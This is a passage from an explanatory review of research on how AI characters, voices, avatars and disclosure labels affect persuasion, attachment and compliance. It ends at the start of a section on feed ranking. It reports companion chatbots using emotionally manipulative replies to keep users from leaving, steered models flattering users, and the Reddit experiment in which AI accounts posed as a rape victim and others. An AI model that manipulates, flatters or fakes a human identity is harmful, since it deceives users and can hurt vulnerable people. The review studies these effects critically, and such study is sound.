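All four avatars increased the number of sustainable choices, by 0.40 to 0.61 compared with the group that had no conversation. The text chatbot made no difference. The fairest comparison is between the text chatbot and the unnamed woman, because both had the same neutral identity and the same facts. People who talked to the woman made about 0.4 more sustainable choices than people who used the text chatbot, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 0.7.

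This is good evidence that the combination of voice and avatar strengthened influence on this task. It can't show which part mattered, because the avatar group heard a voice, saw a face and spoke instead of typing. People generally speak faster than they type, so the spoken conversations may have covered more in the same time. If so, part of the advantage could come from the amount of information, which mattered a lot in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

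The text chatbot's failure is surprising, since text changed opinions in many other experiments, but the chatbot's instructions may explain it. The chatbot could mention the benefits of refills once when relevant, but otherwise gave figures only if people asked, which left it little to persuade them with. An avatar might have a much smaller advantage over a chatbot that argued its case in detail.

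Fame had no detectable effect on the choices. The four avatars didn't differ significantly from one another, although two were among the best-known environmental campaigners in the world and another was an anonymous woman. The face didn't have to be human either, since the whale was as effective as the human avatars. But the whale was still human-like in other ways, because it spoke English in the first person and described what was happening to its home and its pod.

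The effect was also narrow. None of the avatars made people more willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information, and only the whale improved general attitudes to the environment by more than chance would explain. This may be because people wanted to please a character who had just talked to them about packaging, and choosing a product on a screen required no sacrifice. Social presence would predict that, but the experiment didn't test it. How credible people found the avatars didn't explain the general effect.

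About two months later, half of the participants returned. Only those assigned to the whale still made more sustainable choices than those who had had no conversation, a difference of 0.66 products. The researchers didn't show that the whale outperformed the other avatars, and some participants had repeated the conversation in between, so we can't conclude that the whale was uniquely memorable.

### A body

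Robots can have a physical presence as well as a face and a voice, and a body might give a machine authority. In two experiments on this question, participants did a visual search task and received ambiguous feedback on their performance. When they asked to stop, a coach urged them several times to keep practising. The coach was a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao, or a modified Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The coach was either in the room or on a live video link.

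Participants obeyed a robot's requests to continue for up to 11 minutes, though they obeyed a human coach more. The robot's human-like appearance and its presence in the room each had only a weak effect. The researchers found the same in a second experiment with people used to a strict chain of command. The robot's role as coach may have mattered more than its body, so a machine that people accept as being in charge of a task can perhaps keep them working at it without looking human.

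A human-like body doesn't reliably increase trust either. Wallbridge, Zhang and colleagues tested whether using a humanoid robot as a driverless car's talking assistant would protect trust in the car after an accident with a pedestrian. Overall, the robot made no significant difference to trust in the car. One exploratory comparison favoured the robot when the assistant spoke conversationally, but the main analysis showed no sign that the robot's effect depended on how the assistant spoke.

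### Liking a machine without following it

Several of these experiments found that people reacted to a machine as more human without trusting it more or doing more of what it asked. In her doctoral research at Georgia Tech, Sidney Scott-Sharoni found that people like human-like agents more but follow them less, according to the university's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend*, published in December 2025. The university's account covers four experiments, which don't all support that conclusion equally well, and gives no sample sizes.

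In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. Those who rated the AI as more human-like changed their answers less often. This is only a correlation. For example, people with little experience of AI might find it more human-like and also be warier of its answers. In that case, making the AI more mechanical would not affect how often they changed their answers.

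The second experiment compared a human-like voice agent with a robotic one. Participants considered moral questions, such as what to do if a restaurant undercharges you. They liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more. This result supports the conclusion more directly because the experiment compared two designs instead of relying on each person's impression of one.

Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, which the university describes as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans. This is the positive form of the machine heuristic. It fits trivia well, since a computer might be expected to know the correct answers, but it fits the restaurant bill less well. The bill raises a moral question, which people are supposed to think machines are too rigid to judge, so the negative form would have predicted that the human-like agent would do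 better.

Discomfort can't easily explain the result, because people preferred the agent they ignored. They may have resisted the friendlier agent because it seemed to be trying to win them over, which would be an example of persuasion knowledge. Or they may have felt freer to disagree with an agent that seemed like a peer, just as someone may argue with a friend about a bill but accept the total on the till.

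In the third experiment, people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against an AI agent. Each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray each other. Participants became less cooperative toward the human-like agent over time, while their cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. Scott-Sharoni had predicted this because she expected people to retaliate if a human-like agent failed to cooperate.

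Retaliating against an agent is different from ignoring its advice. If people punish a human-like agent but not a robotic one for the same move, the human-like agent has provoked a stronger social response. That would be evidence for social presence, though treating a machine as a social being can make people hostile to it as well as helpful.

The last of the four experiments used a simulation of a self-driving car, and participants did not consistently obey either the human-like or the robotic agent. Georgia Tech still reports that the human-like AI was less effective across all four experiments, and recommends robotic designs where safety depends on compliance. The research justifies testing a safety system on what people do rather than how much they like it. It doesn't establish that people generally obey robotic agents more, especially since the robotic agent had no clear advantage in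 the driving simulation, the most realistic of the four tests.

#### Warmth and competence

People may judge a machine's warmth and its competence separately, which would help explain the gap between liking and compliance. A patient may prefer a kind doctor but still choose a brusque surgeon with a better record. Similarly, a friendly manner might make people like a chatbot without giving them reason to think it knows more.

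Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found this pattern, with higher ratings of human-likeness and no detectable change in perceived competence or trust. The flood experiment also supports it. Yazan and colleagues asked separately about trust in the assistant's competence and about emotional trust, meaning how secure and comfortable people felt relying on it. Among people with equal trust in its competence, those with more emotional trust lost less confidence in the experts. Greater trust in its competence went with a larger loss of confidence in the experts. Both kinds of trust were measured after people had decided, so some participants may have adjusted their trust to match their decision.

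Social presence can also increase without making people more compliant. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn mention a virtual reality experiment in which giving an agent a visible body increased people's sense of its presence but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. Presence may be enough to make people polite, or to make them retaliate, without changing what they choose to eat.

Liking a chatbot could still increase its influence indirectly, by keeping people in the conversation. Users in the six-country experiment wrote longer messages to the human-like chatbots, which also wrote more themselves. If text persuades largely through the amount of information it contains, a likeable machine could change more minds because people talk to it for longer. Experiments that give everyone the same few minutes will underestimate this effect, and they can't show what happens when someone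 talks to a companion chatbot every night for months.

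## Attachment to an AI character over time

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for months may come to care about its replies, tell it things they tell nobody else and feel bad about leaving it. The influence that comes from this attachment is the strongest argument that a persona matters, because people could hardly become so attached to a flood alert or a page of search results.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. General assistants such as ChatGPT were much more popular for this than companion apps.

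### Attachment, dependence and one-sided relationships

*Attachment* is an emotional bond that makes a person want to stay in contact with someone or something and feel distress at losing it. *Dependence* means continuing to want something that no longer brings much pleasure or benefit. Most people are attached to their friends without being dependent on them.

In a one-sided, or parasocial, relationship, only one party knows or cares about the other. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe the intimacy that television viewers felt with performers who didn't know they existed. A chatbot is an odd case because it answers the user and may store facts about her, but there is no good evidence that it cares what happens to her.

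Self-disclosure, memory and apparent care could each help a user become attached to an AI character. Human relationships tend to deepen as people take turns revealing more about themselves, and a chatbot can take its turn by inventing a childhood or a bad day. Software can also summarise each conversation and add the summary to the model's instructions for the next one, so that the chatbot asks on Tuesday about the job interview the user mentioned on Monday. The chatbot can appear to care by expressing concern, or pleasure when the user returns. These features could reinforce each other, since asking about the interview looks like care and may encourage the user to disclose more.

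In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) cite evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form.

### Saying goodbye

Companion app companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first searched conversations from two chatbot services and an earlier experiment for farewells such as "gtg", and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of cases. People rarely announce that they are leaving a news feed, so a farewell gives a chatbot's operator an unusually clear signal that someone is about to go.

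The researchers then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the character, or hinted that the user would miss something. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the overall rate to about 31%.

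These figures come from simulated users in very short chats, so the rate for real users could be higher or lower. The study also can't show that the companies intended this behaviour. Some of the apps offer user-created characters, so a possessive reply may come from a character that somebody wrote to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

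To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat by text for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. Participants then had to send a farewell and received one of six replies at random. After the reply, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
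| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before they go | 55 | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing them by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Mentions "one more thing" before they go | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. Participants rated their feelings afterwards, and the researchers tested which feelings might explain the difference. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after any of the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry participants sent a quick rebuke and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

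A second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding on enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but didn't detectably change how enjoyable people thought continuing would be. But curiosity accounted for only about six or seven seconds of extra time, while the same reply had added more than 80 seconds in the first experiment, so most of the delay must have another cause.

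Politeness may partly explain this. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people in the first experiment had replied to a manipulative message. About 43% of these people answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie described grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after eight that evening. This looks much like the politeness that Nass and his colleagues reported in the 1990s, although Jessie had a name and pleaded with people, unlike their tutoring computer.

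The design may also exaggerate the effect. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they may not have wanted to leave. The neutral reply also ended the conversation, whereas after "one more thing" people had to send another message to hear the rest. A harmless question might have kept them talking nearly as long, but no group received one.

The tactic that kept people longest also relied least on a relationship. A shopping website can show a "before you go" pop-up without any character, while "I need you" only makes sense coming from a character with needs. In the second experiment, the hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that emotional manipulation doesn't require a deep bond. That seems right for this hook, but neither group had time to form such a bond, so the experiment can't show how a plea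 would affect someone who had talked to Jessie for a year.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined that they were using the app. The begging and grabbing replies made them more inclined to stop using it and to criticise it to others. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

### Text and voice over four weeks

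*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that lasted four weeks, long enough for a bond to form. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

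Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. If each mode had about 330 people, a simple comparison between two of them would usually have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Voice is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, such as making people much more dependent than text does, but a small effect remains possible. The result doesn't rule out an effect of persona, because a text chatbot can also have a persona.

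People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to a chatbot more often, and an event such as a divorce might increase both loneliness and chatbot use. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to become more dependent on it, but the trial can't show that these feelings caused the dependence, since they weren't assigned either.

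The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano included such a group in a smaller study, in which 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships.

Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends. The researchers suggest that a desire for connection leads people to see a chatbot as human-like, and that this gives it more influence on their social lives. But the impact ratings covered only the size of the effect, not whether it was good or bad. The correlation fits the researchers' explanation, but because the same people gave both ratings, it would also appear if those who were generally enthusiastic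 about Replika rated everything highly.

### Making one model warmer or colder

Kirk and colleagues provide the best test of whether the character itself matters, because they changed it while holding the schedule constant. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model from Meta, and adjusted how "relationship-seeking" its replies were. The term describes how the model writes and doesn't imply that it wants anything. Such replies contain humour, professed emotions, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user.

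A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that pass through a series of layers. The researchers used pairs of warm and cold replies to train another list, called a steering vector, which makes warm replies more likely when added to the numbers at one layer and cold ones more likely when subtracted. If *h* stands for the original numbers and *v* for the vector, the model continues with

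*h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength. The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (no change) to +1 (intensely friendly). An ordinary instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can undo it by asking a chatbot to behave differently. In simulations, the steered model barely changed when the researchers tried this.

Most of the people surveyed then talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half discussed British policy. Half had a version with memory of earlier conversations.

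People initially found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Averaged over the month, people with a relationship-seeking version felt about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about 10 points better understood. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more and felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Sadness grew over the month in every group, somewhat faster with the friendlier versions, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The feeling of being understood declined over the month.

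Attachment peaked at +0.5, and people liked the model less at +1, the strongest setting. The researchers compare this with the uncanny valley, since people may dislike a machine that claims too much feeling. They also scored 100 commercial and open models and estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was as relationship-seeking as their own model set to about +0.3, close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

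People noticed when the chatbot had memory, but this had no detectable effect on how much they liked it, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. Even without memory, people with a relationship-seeking version were more likely to think that it remembered them. Apparent care may therefore have some of the effect that designers expect from memory, at least over a month of short conversations.

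#### How strong was the bond?

Kirk and colleagues interpret falling appeal combined with rising sadness as an early sign of dependence. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. The classification is much broader than addiction, because it covers anyone whose liking tended to fall while their sadness at the end of each week's conversations tended to rise, even if both changes were small.

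The researchers also used a measure that didn't rely on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. The 44% who said goodbye had reported more sadness than those who left. The rate was highest for a moderately relationship-seeking version, but it was also high for the coldest one, so the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. This result is weaker evidence for an effect of character than the ratings are.

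Using a relationship-seeking version of the AI for a month made no detectable difference to emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so even a small average benefit or harm is unlikely. But the participants were a cross-section of British adults, and an average can hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

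Everyone had the same schedule, so extra sessions can't explain why the friendlier versions produced more attachment. But the further the researchers steered the model toward friendliness, the more it also agreed with and flattered users in a separate test. People may have become attached because the model told them they were right, which a fairly dull character could also do.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

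In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. After protests it restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o and called GPT-4o's successors cold and soulless.

Some users wrote about losing GPT-4o as though someone had died. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and had cried all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects posts in which people described the model as having a soul. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

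ChatGPT had no face, although some of these people may have used its voice mode. The app kept its name and looked much the same after the change, so Rui's user presumably missed the way the old model replied. These posts are good evidence that people can grieve for a character made mostly or entirely of text.

The posts are much weaker evidence about how common such grief was or what caused it. People who didn't care about the change had little reason to post. People also protested for several reasons. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts by theme and found that 14.9% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, while about 15.3% concerned OpenAI's conduct and whether users could trust it. Others discussed users' rights or organised the campaign. Some users simply thought the new model reasoned badly.

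*Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The posts could reflect both, since a person can miss a companion and also notice that its replacement contradicts itself.

Claims about benefits need similar caution. One user credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. The report is sincere and may be true, but nobody knows how they would have fared with a colder model, a human friend or just time.

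One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* regards the attachment itself as a safety problem, because users may fight to keep a model that its developer wants to retire. Users fought to keep GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for a time. Users can do this without the model's encouragement, just as people campaign to save a local pub.

### What a character adds to habit

A machine doesn't need a persona to make people want more of something they don't enjoy. Slot machines do this with near-misses. If dependence means only this kind of wanting, a content feed might produce it too.

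People can come to miss an AI character, and it can appear to understand them and to be hurt when they leave. An article can also move readers to tears, but it can't plausibly plead with them to stay. This kind of influence does seem to require some sort of persona, though text is enough to create one.

A persona doesn't have to be especially warm for people to report feeling attached to it. Across all versions of Kirk and colleagues' model, the average scores for sadness, reliance and feeling understood were between 42 and 50 out of 100, and relationship-seeking replies raised them by only 3 to 10 points compared with cold ones. Much of the reported attachment must therefore have come from something the versions shared, such as daily conversation, or from a tendency to agree with survey questions.

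It is also unclear how far attachment makes people easier to persuade. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to talk to the chatbot each week about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left the results for a separate paper. Without such results, evidence that people miss a character doesn't show that they would follow its advice about money or politics.

The amount of use is the hardest factor to separate from the character. A likeable character may keep people talking for longer, which also gives them more chance to become attached. Kirk and colleagues prevented this by fixing the schedule. They also compared a month of conversations with a single one and found that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month, but they hadn't randomly assigned people to the two schedules. Fang and colleagues let participants choose how much to talk,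 so the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned either. Separating the two would require a trial that randomly assigned both the character and the number of hours, with another group spending the same hours on a feed.

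## Whether it matters that people know it is a machine

A machine can seem human-like even to people who know it is a machine. Everyone in the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues knew they were talking to a machine, yet they rated some versions as more human-like than others. People can also mistake a machine for a person when it barely seems human. Someone who gets the automated text "Parcel left with neighbour" may assume a courier typed it.

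Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or disclosure, helps to show how it influences them. If human-like cues work by fooling people, disclosure should remove most of their influence. If the cues set off social habits, as Nass and Moon argued, they should keep working after disclosure. If people respond mainly to the content, neither the cues nor the disclosure should matter much.

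### Phone calls to truck drivers

YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers and offer them work. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. In the ordinary version, the chatbot introduced itself as the dispatcher and asked whether the driver could take a particular load. Another version opened by saying that the caller was the company's AI customer service. Three more didn't disclose this but made the chatbot sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "super", fillers such as "so, um", or both. The sixth combined the disclosure with both interjections and fillers.

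The table compares five of these versions with the ordinary call, using estimates from Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded (change in percentage points) | Drivers interested in the load (change in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
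| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure led to a fall of 11 percentage points, from roughly 85% of drivers to 74%, which the published abstract describes as a reduction of about 11%. Drivers who heard the disclosure were more likely to hang up, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. But disclosure alone did not detectably change how many drivers were interested in the load.

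UNC Kenan-Flagler also reports that human-like speech worked about equally well whether or not drivers were told the caller was a machine. This holds for drivers' interest in the load, but disclosure still reduced responses to the human-like calls by 5.5 points. Disclosure roughly halved the odds that a driver would respond in both the ordinary and the human-like calls. Human-like speech therefore made up for the disclosure, but there is little sign that it made drivers mind the disclosure less.

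Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of human-like speech to trust, because drivers gave more information to the chatbots that used it. But drivers who stay on the line also have more chances to answer questions, so this is weak evidence of trust. The fillers may instead have helped by slowing the chatbot down, which would make it easier to follow in a noisy cab. Some drivers probably recognised the machine before anyone told them. If so, the experiment understates the difference between believing a caller is human and knowing it is a machine.

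YunYou later adopted the human-like speech. Among 572 drivers whom the chatbot called both before and after the change, responses rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. No comparison group kept the old version, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the rise.

An older experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and colleagues, 2019), found that disclosure had a much larger negative effect. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. If 10 customers in 100 would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about 2 would have bought from the disclosed one.

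Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have used AI now, so the same disclosure might have a smaller effect today. The truck drivers also had more reason to listen, because their chatbot was offering them work instead of asking for money.

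### Arguments with a label

Disclosure has usually mattered less when people read an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third nothing about the author.

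The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. They moved it almost exactly as much with the AI label as with no label, and about 1 point less than with the human label, which was not a significant difference. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so ignored labels don't explain the similar results.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. Within its margin of error, the AI label could have reduced persuasion by nearly 3 points compared with the human label, almost a third of the average change in opinion, or by just under 2 points compared with no label. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label the better guide to a labelling rule, because human writing would normally carry no label. They also corrected the messages' factual errors and chose policies on which few people have strong views, so a label might matter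 more when a message is less accurate or the issue is bitterly disputed.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 participants to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief they held that most experts reject. Participants then exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief using facts. The researchers separately varied whether they introduced GPT-4o as an AI or an "expert" and whether its tone was neutral or human-like.

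Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. However, the word "expert" only implied a person. When the researchers later asked participants given this label about the conversation, 45% described their partner in clearly human terms, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who took the expert for a human changed their minds about as much as those who didn't, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to these two groups.

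#### A contrary result

The label did matter in a newer experiment with a more elaborate deception. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine. Participants debated a COVID conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, or discussed fire departments with it as a control. The researchers told some debaters that they were talking to an AI and others that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. To support these cover stories, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

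Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human. It rose by less than 1 point in the control group. People found the supposed AI less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom to decide. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would reduce confidence more, because people might feel less judged by a machine and think it more neutral.

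The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of those told this. The people who believed it may also have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had moved as much as the people who knew their partner was an AI, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4. If they hadn't moved at all, the gap would be under 2 points.

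Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one because people care more about who is advising them on health, or because people have become warier of chatbots. The stronger deception could also explain the difference. All three explanations could be right, and the two experiments can't distinguish between them. Even in the newer experiment, people who knew they were debating an AI changed their minds.

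Other evidence is similarly mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another experiment it describes, the AI label made people see the source as less competent but didn't reduce their intention to use its advice. A meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

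People's opinion of a particular machine may matter more than whether they know it is a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments lowered people's ratings of a model's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations.

### Fewer conversations or weaker ones

The phone experiments and the argument experiments conflict less than they seem to. Disclosure can affect whether people stay to hear or read a message, and how much the message changes those who do. The companies were phoning people who could hang up at any moment. Participants in the argument experiments had signed up to read or chat, so a label could do little to make them stop.

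Suppose a clinic's voice chatbot phones 1,000 people to encourage them to book a blood pressure check. If it doesn't say it is a machine, 600 people stay on the line and 20% of them book, for a total of 120 bookings. If it does, only 450 stay, but 20% of them still book, for a total of 90. Disclosure reduces bookings by a quarter, even though the conversations are just as persuasive. Researchers would detect this effect only if they counted everyone the clinic phoned, not just the people who stayed on the line.

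The people who hang up may also differ from those who stay. If the extra 150 who hang up would never have booked, the clinic still gets 120 bookings, but from 450 conversations. The booking rate per conversation rises from 20% to 27%, even though the chatbot is no more persuasive.

The truck drivers' results look much like this second case. Among drivers who responded, about 42% were interested in the load after an ordinary call and 49% after a call with disclosure, but the share of all drivers who were interested hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who left when they heard "AI" didn't want the load. Disclosure led to fewer conversations, but there is no good evidence that the company lost any willing drivers because of it.

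The sales calls fit this explanation less well. Luo and colleagues report that their result held up when they allowed for customers who didn't answer or hung up, so disclosure seems to have made the remaining calls less effective too. Those calls were also shorter, so customers who stayed on the line may have heard less of the sales pitch or been only half engaged.

Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't always reduce engagement. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 42.7% of people who were told their partner was an AI dropped out, compared with 47.5% of those who were told it was an expert. People who don't want to hear a sales pitch from a machine may still prefer to talk to one about a belief that others might mock.

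### When a false identity is the evidence

An argument based on published figures is equally sound whether a person or a machine wrote it, but the value of personal testimony depends on who wrote it. If someone writes that they survived a rape and explains how this changed their view of a law, the experience is part of the evidence. A language model has had no such experience, so if it makes the same claim, it gives readers false evidence as well as a false impression of who is writing.

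Disclosure should therefore matter more for testimony than for arguments that readers can check. It should also matter for pictures, because a photograph is good evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. But labels don't reliably help people tell true from false. The Debrief describes a study of science posts on social media in which AI labels could make misinformation more credible and reduce trust in correct information.

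#### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview without telling users, as Willison (2025) describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. People on this Reddit forum post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The comments included false testimony from accounts posing as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

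404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers* reported that the researchers also used a separate AI to search users' posting histories for personal details that might make the replies more persuasive. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments, and that the version tailored to users' characteristics had the highest success rate, at 18%.

Unlike most participants in persuasion research, these people were discussing opinions they had chosen to post, in a place where they normally argued, and didn't know anyone was studying them. The experiment suggests that undisclosed AI comments can change some people's stated views there, and that users may not notice that AI wrote the comments.

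The forum experiment can't show whether the invented life stories made the comments persuasive. Testing that would require posting the same arguments with or without the personal claims, chosen at random. The experiment also can't show what disclosure would have done, because users didn't know that an AI had written any of the comments. The success rate may not apply elsewhere, since people who post on this forum have already said they are open to changing their minds. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published, which makes them harder for other researchers to check.

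The main ethical objection is that users never agreed to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Retraction Watch reported that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief legal officer called it "improper and highly unethical". The deception also risked further harm, because someone who had been raped might have confided in an account that falsely claimed the same experience.

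The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. It is useful to know how persuasive hidden AI accounts are, since someone running a propaganda campaign would not ask for consent. But the experiment could not isolate the effect of the false identities, which weakens this defence.

Ballot and colleagues used a more acceptable method than the Reddit experiment to study an AI posing as a human. They recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, instructed the model to admit that it was an AI if asked, and afterwards told everyone the truth and let them withdraw their data. Paid volunteers may behave differently from people arguing on a forum, but this experiment, unlike the one on Reddit, could compare an AI presented as human with one disclosed as an AI.

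## Feeds, rankings and interface design

A disclosure label, which tells people who or what is addressing them, would add little to a news feed or a sign-up form, because few people mistake either for a person. In *Persuasive Computers*, an early paper on technology designed to change what people think or do, Fogg (1998) argued that computers can influence people in three ways, only one of which involves anything like a character.

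As a *tool*, a computer makes an action easier or gives people information they can use. A heart-rate monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when a runner's pulse leaves a chosen range. As a *medium*, it gives people an experience. Fogg's example was a museum exhibit in which visitors made imaginary choices about sex and saw how those choices affected their risk of catching HIV. As a *social actor*, it creates a relationship, as the character HB did by praising children for eating fruit and vegetables.

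These functions often overlap. Fogg imagined an office recycling bin that calculates how many trees the staff have saved and shows a picture of a growing tree. The number and the picture might both encourage recycling without any character to present them. A news feed is mainly a medium, because it carries other people's posts, but it is also a tool, because it saves users from having to look for them.

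Fogg counted influence as persuasion only if somebody intended it, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas doesn't qualify. The feed experiments measure influence whether or not anybody intended it.

### How software ranks a feed

A recommender system chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. A typical social media feed works roughly like this:

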